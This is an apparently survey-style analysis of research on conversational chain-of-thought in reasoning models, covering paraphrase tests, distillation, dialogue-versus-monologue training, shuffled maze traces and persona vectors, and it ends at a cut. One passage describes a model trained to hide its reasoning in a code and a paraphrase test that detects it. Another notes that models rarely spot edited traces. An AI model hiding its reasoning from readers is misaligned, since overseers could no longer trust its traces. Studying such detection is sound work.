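The largest test on reasoning models comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They tested nine open-weight models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reword everything before the cut. The original model then continued from the reworded text eight times.

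Because they selected problems the models had already solved, some drop is likely even without rewording. A better comparison is another of their edits, in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote one correct step and left the earlier text alone. These are the success rates on mathematics with the cut at 10%:

| Model | One step from another model | Opening reworded |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% |
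| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% |

The five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 to 18 points, and Nemotron lost 19, while the other three barely changed. Similarly, banning "Wait" hurt some distilled models but hardly affected QwQ. A model that learned to reason by copying traces may depend more on their wording.

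Rewording did the most damage when it covered the least text. With the cut at 90%, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B succeeded 96.9% of the time. A later cut leaves the model less to get wrong, but the opening tenth of a trace also has little content to lose, so the new wording probably did its damage by changing how the model wrote the rest. In one published example, "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" became "To solve this problem, I need to find". The new version sounds like the start of a textbook solution, and a distilled model may go on to write one.

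Von Recum and colleagues favour the explanation that rewording reduces expressions of doubt. A classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences in unedited traces as doubtful, compared with 6.8% in the reworded text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. They conclude that rewording removes a signal that helps models correct themselves.

Doubt is partly content, so a paraphrase control has to preserve it. Their classifier counted a sentence as doubtful if it indicated an error or something irrelevant in the earlier reasoning. GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of the rewrites equivalent to the originals, depending on the subject, but it may have overlooked small changes such as the loss of a doubt. In the published example, the original includes a question about whether "there's a simpler way", which the rewrite replaces with a decision to use one. The drop in accuracy may therefore come partly from missing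 doubts and not only from a missing conversational style.

Removing doubt from a trace and shortening it does not always lower accuracy either. Rewording shortened QwQ's traces by 44% on average with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas Nemotron's traces more than tripled in length and its accuracy still fell substantially.

Von Recum and colleagues also added "Wait" immediately after each edit, on logic problems. After an early rewording, this raised the share of problems that a model solved in most of its eight attempts by 3.0 points. The gain was 3.2 points after a random Wikipedia passage and 20.5 points after the start of an unrelated train of thought. "Wait" seems to help models recover from many kinds of disruption, so the gain after rewording isn't good evidence that the model needed the second voice restored.

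A model might also do worse because it notices the tampering. Results from Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* make this unlikely. They warned four large open-weight models that someone might have edited their traces, but the models were still usually no better than chance at detecting a paraphrase. When told that one step had been paraphrased, the models found the right step less than 10% of the time. However, a model that can't report a change may still respond to it. Von Recum and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used the models' activations to distinguish native from reworded text with up to 99.6% accuracy, though it could presumably rely on the differences in wording.

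### Comparing a model's own traces

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared short and long traces without rewording either. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On the 500-problem MATH-500 set, the longer traces were 1.9 points more accurate for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 points less accurate for 13 other reasoning models.

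Wang and Reid then labelled the extra text without knowing which trace had reached the right answer. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer trace was correct than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was correct, both in the distilled models and in the other reasoning models. This suggests that checking helps and that elaboration and restatement don't, but it is only a correlation, because the study did not control when the models checked. It also compared traces of different lengths, not dialogue with monologue, so it gives only indirect evidence about conversational form.

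Their rewriting experiments show that wording can matter a little even when content stays fixed. They produced concise and wordy versions of the same reasoning, and the wordy ones typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Padding the concise version to the same length with fluent but irrelevant text gave little or none of this benefit.

### Crossing content with form

The studies above change either the content of a trace or its style, and sometimes both by accident. A two-by-two design varies them separately. For the Countdown puzzle from the first section, which asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, the four versions of a partial trace could be:

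| | Dialogue | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| **Check present** | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. Nice, we've hit the target! Wait, that leaves out the 30. | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, which equals the target. This sum leaves out the 30. |
| **Check absent** | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. Nice, we've hit the target! | 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, which equals the target. |

All four versions stop before a valid solution, so the model can't just copy the answer. The researchers have the model continue from each version on many puzzles, and they record its accuracy. The effect of content is the average accuracy with checks minus the average without them. The effect of form is the average for dialogue minus the average for monologue. The interaction is dialogue's advantage over monologue with checks minus its advantage without them.

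Here are three invented sets of results, in percentages and percentage points:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with checks | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Monologue with checks | 73 | 60 | 64 |
| Dialogue without checks | 53 | 52 | 62 |
| Monologue without checks | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| **Effect of content** | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| **Effect of form** | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 14 | 0 |

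Dialogue with checks scores 74% in every case, so we can't tell from that score alone why it works. In Case A, the checks account for nearly all of the improvement and the voices add almost nothing. In Case B, the conversational form helps only when there is a check to express, perhaps because the model is more likely to act on "Wait, that leaves out the 30" than on a flat statement of the same fact. This would be the most interesting result for anyone who thinks the voices matter. In Case C, dialogue helps equally with or without checks, which might mean that an informal style leads the model to write more or try more options.

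Measuring an interaction takes a lot of data. With 500 separate puzzles for each version, the 14-point interaction in Case B has a standard error of about 4.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 22. A 3-point interaction would be too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Using the same puzzles for all four versions should reduce the standard error, but the puzzles must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. QwQ still succeeded about 99% of the time after rewording, so it would show almost no interaction on the mathematics problems that von Recum and colleagues used.

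Leaving out a check doesn't stop the model from adding one. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of their 36 models seemed to gain only 2.7 points from reasoning when they asked it for a direct answer, but 16.0 when they forced one. Researchers should therefore run the four versions twice, once forcing an immediate answer and once letting the model continue. The first run tests how the model uses the text it has, although on Countdown this may be too hard if the text doesn't contain a solution. The second also tests how the text affects what the model writes next, including any checks it adds.

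### Making the comparison fair

The rewrite should change as little as possible. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) includes a prompt close to what this experiment needs, with instructions to turn only the "self-talk" into declarative sentences, avoid words like "I" and "let's", add nothing, and copy everything else exactly. The two versions should also be about the same length, since a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers.

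Someone then has to verify that the content is the same, and automatic judges are biased. Wang and Reid compared an LLM judge with a trained classifier that used the structure of the calculations. On arithmetic, the classifier accepted wordy rewrites 18 to 32 points less often than concise ones, while the LLM judge accepted wordy ones more often. A structural comparison could also miss a repeated check, because redoing a sum produces no new number. It would be safer to extract a plain list of proposals, checks and corrections from each version and have a judge compare the lists without being told which came from the dialogue.

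A rewording test needs more than one paraphraser, because a single paraphraser's habits could produce the result. Wang and Reid found that wordy rewrites helped the small model OLMo-2-7B on school mathematics by 0.6 points when OLMo wrote them and by 4.1 points when the stronger Qwen3-32B did. Qwen's wordy rewrites also tended to be longer, so better prose may not fully explain the larger gain.

If rewording has no effect, the researchers need to show that their test could have detected one. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, did this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a code, with ordinary words standing for numbers and key terms. A paraphrase should break such a code. They measured the damage with

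$$\text{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}$$

where $p_{\text{orig}}$ and $p_{\text{para}}$ are the probabilities of the model's original answer after the original and reworded traces. Zero means no effect, and values towards −1 mean that the answer became much less likely. The score detected the coded model on all three tasks, though the signal faded later in training, and a second paraphraser gave similar scores.

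The formula exaggerates small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 scores about −0.50, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 scores only −0.40. Studies that use it should report accuracy as well.

The most important control is a reworded dialogue that keeps both voices but changes the sentences. In an invented example, a model scores 76% from its own trace, 71% from a reworded dialogue and 69% from a monologue. Rewording lowers the score by 5 points even with both voices kept, so the conversational form accounts for at most 2 of the 7 points between the original and the monologue. Without the control, all 7 points could be wrongly credited to the voices. None of the paraphrase studies described here includes this control.

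### Reasoning in an unfamiliar style

Rewriting a trace can lower accuracy even when the content is perfectly preserved, because a model may reason worse in any style that isn't its own. A monologue could hurt a model trained only on a chatty style, just as a chatty style would hurt a model trained to write terse proofs. The drop would then be due to the unfamiliar style, not the number of voices.

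Rewrites are unfamiliar to the target model. In a pilot, Wang and Reid tested whether the first token of each of 335 wordy rewrites could plausibly have been the model's own choice. All 335 failed, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt.

Experiments from May 2026 support the idea that training on an unfamiliar style can harm a model. The researchers trained several models on another model's replies to everyday chat requests. The models mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Imitating a weaker model doesn't fully explain this, because Qwen models also got worse after training on stronger models' replies.

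The damage was shallow. A little training on chat replies that the model had written before the change usually restored most of its mathematical ability, even though the replies were unrelated to the test problems. Starting an answer with some of the model's original text also helped, which is especially relevant here because this method changes only the text and not the weights. It helped a Qwen model trained on Llama's replies much more quickly than it helped Llama models, so the text probably wasn't just supplying part of the solution.

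Two further results suggest that reasoning style is the cause. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did far less damage, even though those lists were harder to predict than the chat replies. Models also lost less ability when they were trained with reasoning mode off and tested with it on, presumably because the training hadn't changed the style of their traces. The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak alone but compelling together, which seems about right.

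One of their findings limits the confound. Models trained on their own replies, written in a pirate's style, lost little or no mathematical ability. So an unusual voice isn't necessarily harmful, and the damage may come from another model's habits of breaking down and checking a problem. This is a reason for a paraphrase control to include traces the model has rewritten itself, as well as traces rewritten by outside paraphrasers.

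A more decisive test would take traces from two models with opposite habits and reword them as dialogue and as monologue. The previous section described such a pair, built on the same base. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B almost never writes "wait", while a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces writes it constantly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dialogue helps the R1-trained model by 6 points and hurts Open-Reasoner-Zero by 6. The average effect is then zero, and each model does best in its own style. If dialogue instead helps the R1-trained model by 6 points and Open-Reasoner-Zero by 2, the average benefit is 4 points, and familiarity alone can't explain it.

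### Reasoning inside a conversation with a user

*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, March 2026) tested eight models on the same travel problems, both as isolated questions and as part of a conversation with a customer. The problems included adding up ticket prices and finding the last train to arrive before sunset. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated questions and substantially lower in conversation. In one example, the prompt gave sunset as 19:57, but the model told the customer it was at 9:20pm and recommended a train that arrived after dark. These results don't necessarily show that dialogue is bad for reasoning.

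Spreading the problem over several turns lowered scores the most. Merging the customer's requests into one message raised scores, and so, often, did removing the model's software tools. Telling the models to act as travel assistants lowered scores for about half of them, even on isolated questions. In conversation, the models wrote shorter replies and often gave an answer before justifying it.

A dialogue inside a trace differs in almost all of these respects. It has no customer, tools or separate turns, and the model writes all of it before answering. It also tends to add working, whereas conversation with a user cut the working short. Kartáč and colleagues call reasoning models an obvious remedy, because such models keep their working separate from the reply, but consider them too slow and expensive for this use. Their result therefore doesn't count against voices in a trace. But it suggests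 that experimenters should avoid adding speaker names or chat formatting to the dialogue version of a trace, since these could make the model answer as briefly as it would a customer.

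## Training models on conversational, monologue and corrupted traces

Rewording a trace tests a model that is already trained. Researchers can also change the traces a model is trained on, which helps show where the conversational style comes from and whether training on dialogue improves reasoning more than training on monologue does.

### Where the style comes from

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared several models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Three of them (DAPO-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and SimpleRL-32B) learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers distilled another from DeepSeek-R1, which wrote one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They then trained the base model to reproduce these solutions, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers.

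They then counted words in the models' solutions to the 2024 AIME. The distilled model often used "wait" and "maybe". The models trained by reinforcement learning mostly wrote in numbered steps and almost never used those words or "alternatively". The base model also rarely used such words, while DeepSeek-R1, the distilled model's teacher, used them much as the distilled model did. In this family of models, then, the conversational style came from the teacher.

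Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. If a base model writes "hold on" in one attempt out of 10,000, and training samples 16 attempts per question, the phrase will appear for only about 13 of 8,000 questions. Some of those attempts will be wrong, so training has little chance to make the phrase common. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did start writing "wait" more often under reinforcement learning alone, but its base model is about 20 times the size of Qwen2.5-32B and presumably already wrote the word often enough for training to reinforce it.

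DeepSeek-AI also rewrote early training traces in a readable, first-person style before training DeepSeek-R1 on them. The voice in the traces of R1, and of models distilled from it, is therefore partly the developers' choice, so we can't assume that the model discovered it because it helped it get right answers.

Self-correction doesn't depend on this style. Hu and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5-32B base model and its descendants trained by reinforcement learning can all backtrack and verify, though they rarely write "wait". In their Countdown experiments, Lee and colleagues likewise found much of the checking mechanism in a model not yet trained by reinforcement learning.

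### Learning from a conversational teacher

The distilled model was also the most accurate, although it learned from only 920 examples and the others had between 8,000 and 57,000 problems to practise on. The scores below are percentages averaged over repeated runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Tokens per AIME 2024 response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 13,975 |
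| DAPO-32B | 50.6 | 48.7 | 68.0 | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 41.9 | 57.7 | 90.7 | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 27.3 | 48.4 | 89.2 | 1,182 |
| Base model | 16.8 | 34.9 | 70.1 | 1,148 |

(DAPO-32B's low score on MATH-500 is probably misleading. It trained only on problems with whole-number answers, and sometimes replaced a fraction it had worked out with a whole number.)

Hu and colleagues attribute the distilled model's lead to "flexible reasoning". They had GPT-4o count two behaviours in each response: trying another perspective or approach, and monitoring one's own reasoning for errors. The distilled model showed both far more often than the others, and models with higher counts tended to score higher.

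This is weak evidence that the conversational style helps. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than Qwen2.5-32B and better at mathematics, and its solutions contain good mathematics as well as hesitation. A student model could learn useful methods from them and also pick up the hesitation. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which lacks the conversational vocabulary, came within about three points of the distilled model on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, although it was far behind on the competition problems.

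The counts are also not adjusted for length. Hu and colleagues point out that the distilled model showed more of both behaviours on harder problems, with 15.5 instances per response on AIME 2024 and 11.3 on MATH-500, but its AIME responses were more than three times as long. Dividing the averages gives about 1.1 instances per 1,000 tokens on AIME and 2.7 on MATH-500, so the behaviours were denser on the easier problems. GPT-4o may miss more of them in very long texts, which would explain part of the difference.

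They also banned the distilled model from writing the words that most distinguished it from DAPO-32B, including "wait", "maybe", "alternatively", "but" and "me". Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 50.3% on AIME 2024 and from 93.8% to 91.7% on MATH-500. The two behaviours persisted but became less common, in some cases by nearly half. In one published example, the model switched to Chinese to express a doubt and then continued in English.

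The drop fits the earlier evidence that some distilled models depend on these words. However, the experiment has no control that removes other, equally common words, and "but" and "me" are hard to avoid in any English text. Having to switch languages in the middle of a proof may also lower performance by itself. The workaround suggests that distillation taught the model to reconsider its approach, and that the English markers are only its usual way of writing this down.

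### What a reward for right answers produces

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversational behaviours appear without a conversational teacher. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown puzzles with the reward

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the response has the required tags around its reasoning and its answer. The reward has no term for questions, disagreement or checking.

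Over 250 training steps, accuracy on 1,024 separate puzzles rose from near zero to about 58%. Kim and colleagues counted the conversational behaviours at regular intervals, using the same LLM judge they had used on larger models. Question answering increased first, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts of perspective. Reconciliation hardly increased. Perspective shifts peaked at around step 160 and then declined. Kim and colleagues attribute this decline to the model reaching answers with fewer changes of approach.

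They illustrate the change with two traces. At step 40, the model lists possible expressions for a puzzle without checking whether any reaches the target, and many use numbers that the puzzle doesn't provide. By step 120, they write, "two distinctive simulated personas have emerged" that refer to themselves as "we". The judge describes one as a diligent calculator and the other as an evaluator who steps back to assess progress.

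In the step-120 trace, the model tries to make 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. It makes eight attempts and writes after each one that the result is not 14. The judge recorded eight instances of question answering, eight conflicts of perspective and eight verifications, one of each per attempt. All eight conflicts are in turns that the judge assigned to the calculator, and none involves the evaluator, supposedly the other party to the conversation.

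In this trace, "conflict of perspectives" means a failed attempt. The model that Lee and colleagues trained on Countdown also marked each failure, by writing "(not 28)", and few readers would take that for two people talking. If the judge scored other traces in the same way, the rise in conflict during training mostly reflects the model learning to test its guesses. Learning to do this is a real improvement and probably explains much of the rise in accuracy, but it isn't evidence that the model learned to converse.

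The evaluator doesn't help with the puzzle either. After the fifth attempt it remarks that "we need to rethink our approach", but the next attempt just rearranges a sum the model has already tried twice. The eight attempts include only four different sums, and none uses multiplication or division. The evaluator finally suggests that the puzzle may be impossible, but 44 − (66 − 56) × 3 = 14 solves it. One trace can't represent a whole training run, but Kim and colleagues chose this one to show distinct personas emerging.

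Perspective shifts became rarer as the model got better. If the benefit came from moving between viewpoints, we might expect pressure to be accurate to keep increasing these shifts. A single search process would produce the decline, since a searcher that makes better guesses needs fewer of them. An internal debate that became more efficient could also produce it, so the decline only slightly favours the simpler explanation of a single search.

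### Dialogue against monologue

To test whether conversational structure helps a model learn, Kim and colleagues added a training stage before reinforcement learning. They had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct write dialogues in which two, three or four characters solve a problem together, and kept 600 that reached the right answer. It also wrote ordinary step-by-step monologues solving the same 600 problems. They trained one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B on 500 of the dialogues and another on 500 of the monologues, and kept the rest for validation. They then trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

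The model that started with dialogues learned faster. At step 40 it solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the monologue model. With Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from a different company, the dialogue model scored 11% at step 70 and 40% at step 150, while the monologue model scored 5% and about 18%.

It is less clear whether the advantage lasts. In the main text, Kim and colleagues write that the dialogue models "reach higher asymptotic accuracy", but the caption under the learning curves reads "though both eventually converge". Convergence seems to apply to Qwen. According to another caption, the untuned Qwen model also catches up eventually. The two Llama models were still far apart at step 150. The safest summary is that dialogue gave Qwen an early advantage and Llama a larger one that lasted well into training.

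With 1,024 test puzzles, a difference of 10 points is about five standard errors, so the choice of puzzles can't explain it. Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. During reinforcement learning, accuracy can start rising quickly either early or late, depending on which attempts happen to succeed at the start. Each condition therefore needs several runs with different random seeds before a gap at one checkpoint is good evidence that the conditions differ.

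Kim and colleagues conclude that "conversational structure itself" drives the improvement, because both datasets have the same problems and the same correct answers. But the datasets differ in several other ways:

| | Dialogue data | Monologue data |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and final answers | Same 600 | Same 600 |
| Model that wrote the examples | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
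| Descriptions of characters | One for each speaker, before the reasoning | None |
| Instructions on disagreement | Told that disagreements can help | None |
| Length | Longer in all three published pairs | Shorter in all three |
| Errors and corrections | Present in some examples | Not matched to the dialogues |

In one published example, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and least common multiple is 112. The monologue goes through the two relevant pairs of factors, (1, 14) and (2, 7), and reaches the answer, 72, without a mistake. In the dialogue, one character wrongly discards the pair (2, 7). The other objects with "Wait a second" and explains why the pair is valid, and the first character concedes.

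This dialogue contains an error, the reason it is an error, and a recovery, none of which appear in the monologue. Countdown requires recovering from bad guesses, so a model trained on the dialogue might learn faster because of the corrections, even without named speakers. The comparison changes both form and content, as many of the paraphrase experiments did.

Other examples don't have this difference. In the dialogue for a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, three characters take turns reporting one swap each, and nobody makes a mistake or disagrees. This dialogue differs from the matching monologue mainly in having speakers and being more than twice as long, not counting the character descriptions. A simple follow-up would be to train one model on the dialogues that contain a correction and another on those that don't. If the dialogues without corrections gave the same head start,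 the case for conversational form would be much stronger.

Length could matter by itself. A model that learns to write longer responses has room for more attempts on each puzzle, and longer examples also give it more tokens to learn from. For Llama, Kim and colleagues merged the characters' turns into a single block of reasoning to make the lengths comparable. Merging removes some of the formatting but doesn't shorten the speech. Llama's training data therefore probably had fewer explicit signs of separate speakers than Qwen's, yet Llama had the larger advantage. The models differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but we would not expect this result if clearly separated voices caused the advantage.

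Some differences worked against dialogue. The character descriptions used up some of the 1,024 tokens allowed for each response. The dialogues also put the final answer in a different tag from the one the reward requires, so the Qwen model had to unlearn that format unless the researchers converted the tags. A script with a cast list is also less familiar to a language model than a worked solution. The head start is more impressive given these disadvantages, but they don't show what caused it.

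It is also unclear what the models trained on. Kim and colleagues describe both datasets as solutions to Countdown problems, but all three full examples they publish are other kinds of problem: number theory, combinatorics and the ball swaps. If the training data was such a mixture, the models learned a more general habit from the dialogues than the description suggests, because they had to apply it to a puzzle they had not seen solved.

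### Transfer to political claims

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a very different task. They first trained models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to classify 23,299 political claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, as true, half true or false. The dialogue-trained models improved faster early on than models with no preliminary training.

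The model trained on dialogues about Countdown arithmetic problems also had a faster start at assessing political claims, but that experiment has no monologue condition. On Countdown, the untuned base model learned more slowly than both the dialogue and monologue models, so worked examples of either kind seem to help. The faster start on political claims might also come from practice at writing out some reasoning and finishing with an answer in the right place. Adding a model trained on GPT-4.1's monologues would show how much of the transfer depends on dialogue.

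### Traces from the wrong problem

The comparisons so far assume that a model learns from the meaning of its training traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training models on problems paired with traces from other problems.

Their task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. A standard search algorithm, A*, produced the training traces. At each stage A* looks at the cell with the lowest value of

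$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from there to the goal if there were no walls. The traces record each cell that the algorithm adds to its list of candidates and each cell it finishes with. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace that a model writes. Nobody can do this reliably for traces in ordinary English.

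The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the mazes and their solutions, others also saw the correct A* traces, and a third group saw traces that the researchers had shuffled among the mazes. A shuffled trace has the right form, but it describes a search through a different maze with different walls, often starting from a different place. They later ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 mazes and traces written in English sentences. All the models in this table trained on mazes of narrow corridors without loops, and the figures are the percentages of test mazes solved:

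| Model and test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small model, long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, same kind as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

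For the small models, training on irrelevant traces worked about as well as training on correct ones, and both worked far better than training without traces. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, even when their solution was right. In another set of small models, trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, those given shuffled traces scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those given correct traces. A repeat with a different random seed gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

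Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace can improve accuracy without meaning what it appears to mean. They suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of shuffled traces approached 100%. One plausible reason is that a model trained on a mixture has trouble learning whether to rely on the trace, while a model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content and find the path from the maze itself.

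Models trained on shuffled traces may also have done better partly because correct A* traces are hard to write. A model that goes wrong while writing one may never recover, whereas a model that fluently writes an irrelevant trace and then stops can still give an answer. Across the test mazes, 31% to 36% of the traces from models trained on correct traces contained a line too malformed for the checking program to read, compared with 4% to 10% for models trained on shuffled traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also report that models often kept writing up to the 32,000-token limit without giving a valid solution.

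The results for Qwen3-8B are quite different. For this pretrained model, the content of the traces mattered, and their form alone gave no clear benefit. Training on correct traces beat training on shuffled ones on all five kinds of maze tested, by almost 23 points on long corridors. On four of the five, shuffled traces did worse than solutions alone. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, because training on shuffled traces raised accuracy far above its level before this training, but training on solutions alone did the same.

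The models that Kim and colleagues trained were also pretrained, so the Qwen3-8B result is more relevant to their experiment. It makes the unmatched corrections in the dialogues more worrying, because a pretrained model can evidently learn from a trace's content. The small-model results also show that extra tokens in a consistent format can sometimes help a model even when they are unrelated to the problem, so a fair comparison of dialogue and monologue has to match length as well as content.

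In small models trained on correct traces for mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning that rewarded the solution raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A voice that helps the model at the start of such training could presumably remain in the trace without helping by the end, although nobody seems to have tested this with conversational traces.

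### Copying how long a hard problem takes

A model can also copy the link between trace length and problem difficulty without copying the reason for it. A* writes more lines for mazes that need more searching, so the length of its trace measures difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues compared the lengths of A*'s traces with those of their models' traces. For a small model, the rank correlation was 0.98 on the kind of maze it trained on, but 0.02 on mazes with randomly placed walls.

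They also gave the model 100 grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal. It solved five of them and often wrote until it ran out of space. A* solves these grids easily, but they look unlike anything in the training data.

This bears on the second section's finding that DeepSeek-R1's traces contained more conflict and more changes of perspective on harder problems. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversational structure is more than stylistic. But a model can learn from examples to produce long, conflicted reasoning on certain kinds of problems, even when it doesn't need that reasoning to solve them. Researchers could test for this with problems that look harder or easier than they are, such as an easy problem written in the style of a hard competition question. If the trace for the easy problem contains as much conflict as the traces for hard ones, the model is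 responding to how the problem looks.

Hu and colleagues' distilled model wrote more on harder benchmarks, averaging about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and 4,200 on MATH-500. The base model also wrote about twice as much on AIME as on MATH-500, so the tendency didn't begin with distillation. These are averages over whole benchmarks, so we can't tell from them whether response length increases with difficulty from one problem to the next.

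### What faster learning shows

If the head start from dialogue survives repeated runs and better controls, it would show that conversational examples are a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Each training step in Kim and colleagues' experiments used 128 puzzles with four attempts each, or 512 attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts at the start has about 10 successes per step to learn from, but it would have about 20 if dialogues made its early attempts varied enough to raise that rate to 4%. A small early difference could therefore grow quickly, and it can vanish once both models succeed often.

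A model trained on dialogue might keep its characters, or it might drop them and keep only the habit of checking. Its final accuracy would look the same either way, so accuracy can't show whether the voices still do anything at the end of training. To find out, researchers would have to see whether the finished model still writes in several voices, and then apply the tests from the previous sections, such as removing one voice's turns or rewriting them as monologue.

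In the maze experiments, training small models on shuffled traces raised their accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. Yet the traces that the trained models wrote described searches through mazes the models had not been given. The searches in the traces were therefore not guiding the models to the exit, even though training on shuffled traces had improved their accuracy.

Better training data could at least separate the possible causes. Researchers could apply the two-by-two design from the previous section to the training examples and train a model on each of the four versions. The published experiment roughly compares two of them. At step 40, the model trained on dialogue that sometimes includes corrections scored 38%, and the model trained on monologue, with fewer corrections judging by the examples, scored 28%. If the missing versions scored a hypothetical 36% for monologue with corrections and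 30% for dialogue without them, corrections would add 8 points on average and dialogue only 2. If those two scores were swapped, dialogue would add 8 points and corrections 2. The published results fit either hypothetical outcome.

Even a result that favours dialogue would not settle the stronger claims about the voices. A single network learns to predict every character's words, and it could produce the same text and learning curve with or without a separate internal state for each character.

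## Probing activations for separate perspectives

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it has a separate internal state for each voice. An activation at one layer is a list of several thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the points lie further in some direction whenever a model writes cautiously, that direction may represent caution. Researchers call a direction a persona vector when it represents a trait or a role.

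The term "persona vector" suggests more than the method can show. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that the field has no precise definition of a persona and uses the word interchangeably with traits, roles and characters. The paper treats a persona as a behavioural disposition. On that definition, a "verifier" direction is at most a tendency to verify, which doesn't imply a separate perspective, since the same person can switch between verifying and guessing.

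### From two prompts to a direction

The standard recipe is the difference of means. To get a "planner" direction, Herrmann and colleagues told a model to "Respond like a strategic planner" and collected its responses, $Y^+$. They told the same model "Do not plan or outline" and collected another set, $Y^-$. They then averaged the activations at layer $l$ over the tokens of each set and subtracted:

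$$v_l = \bar{a}_l(Y^+) - \bar{a}_l(Y^-)$$

Features that the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, roughly cancel, which leaves the differences between them, including unwanted side effects such as longer answers or more numbered lists. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses a judge model to score each response for the persona and for coherence, and keeps only the responses that pass both checks. This removes failed imitations but leaves the side effects.

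To see how strongly a direction is present at token $t$, researchers project the activation onto it:

$$s_t = \frac{\langle v, a_t \rangle}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose the space has only two dimensions and $v$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, 1) scores (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and an activation of (−1, 2) scores (−3 + 8)/5 = 1. Repeating this at every token gives a curve over the whole trace. Eight directions give eight curves, which Herrmann and colleagues together call the polylogue.

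For models that write a trace before answering, the researchers computed the directions only from the text after the trace, then tracked them through the trace. This assumes that the network represents planning in much the same way in both places.

### Eight roles in four models

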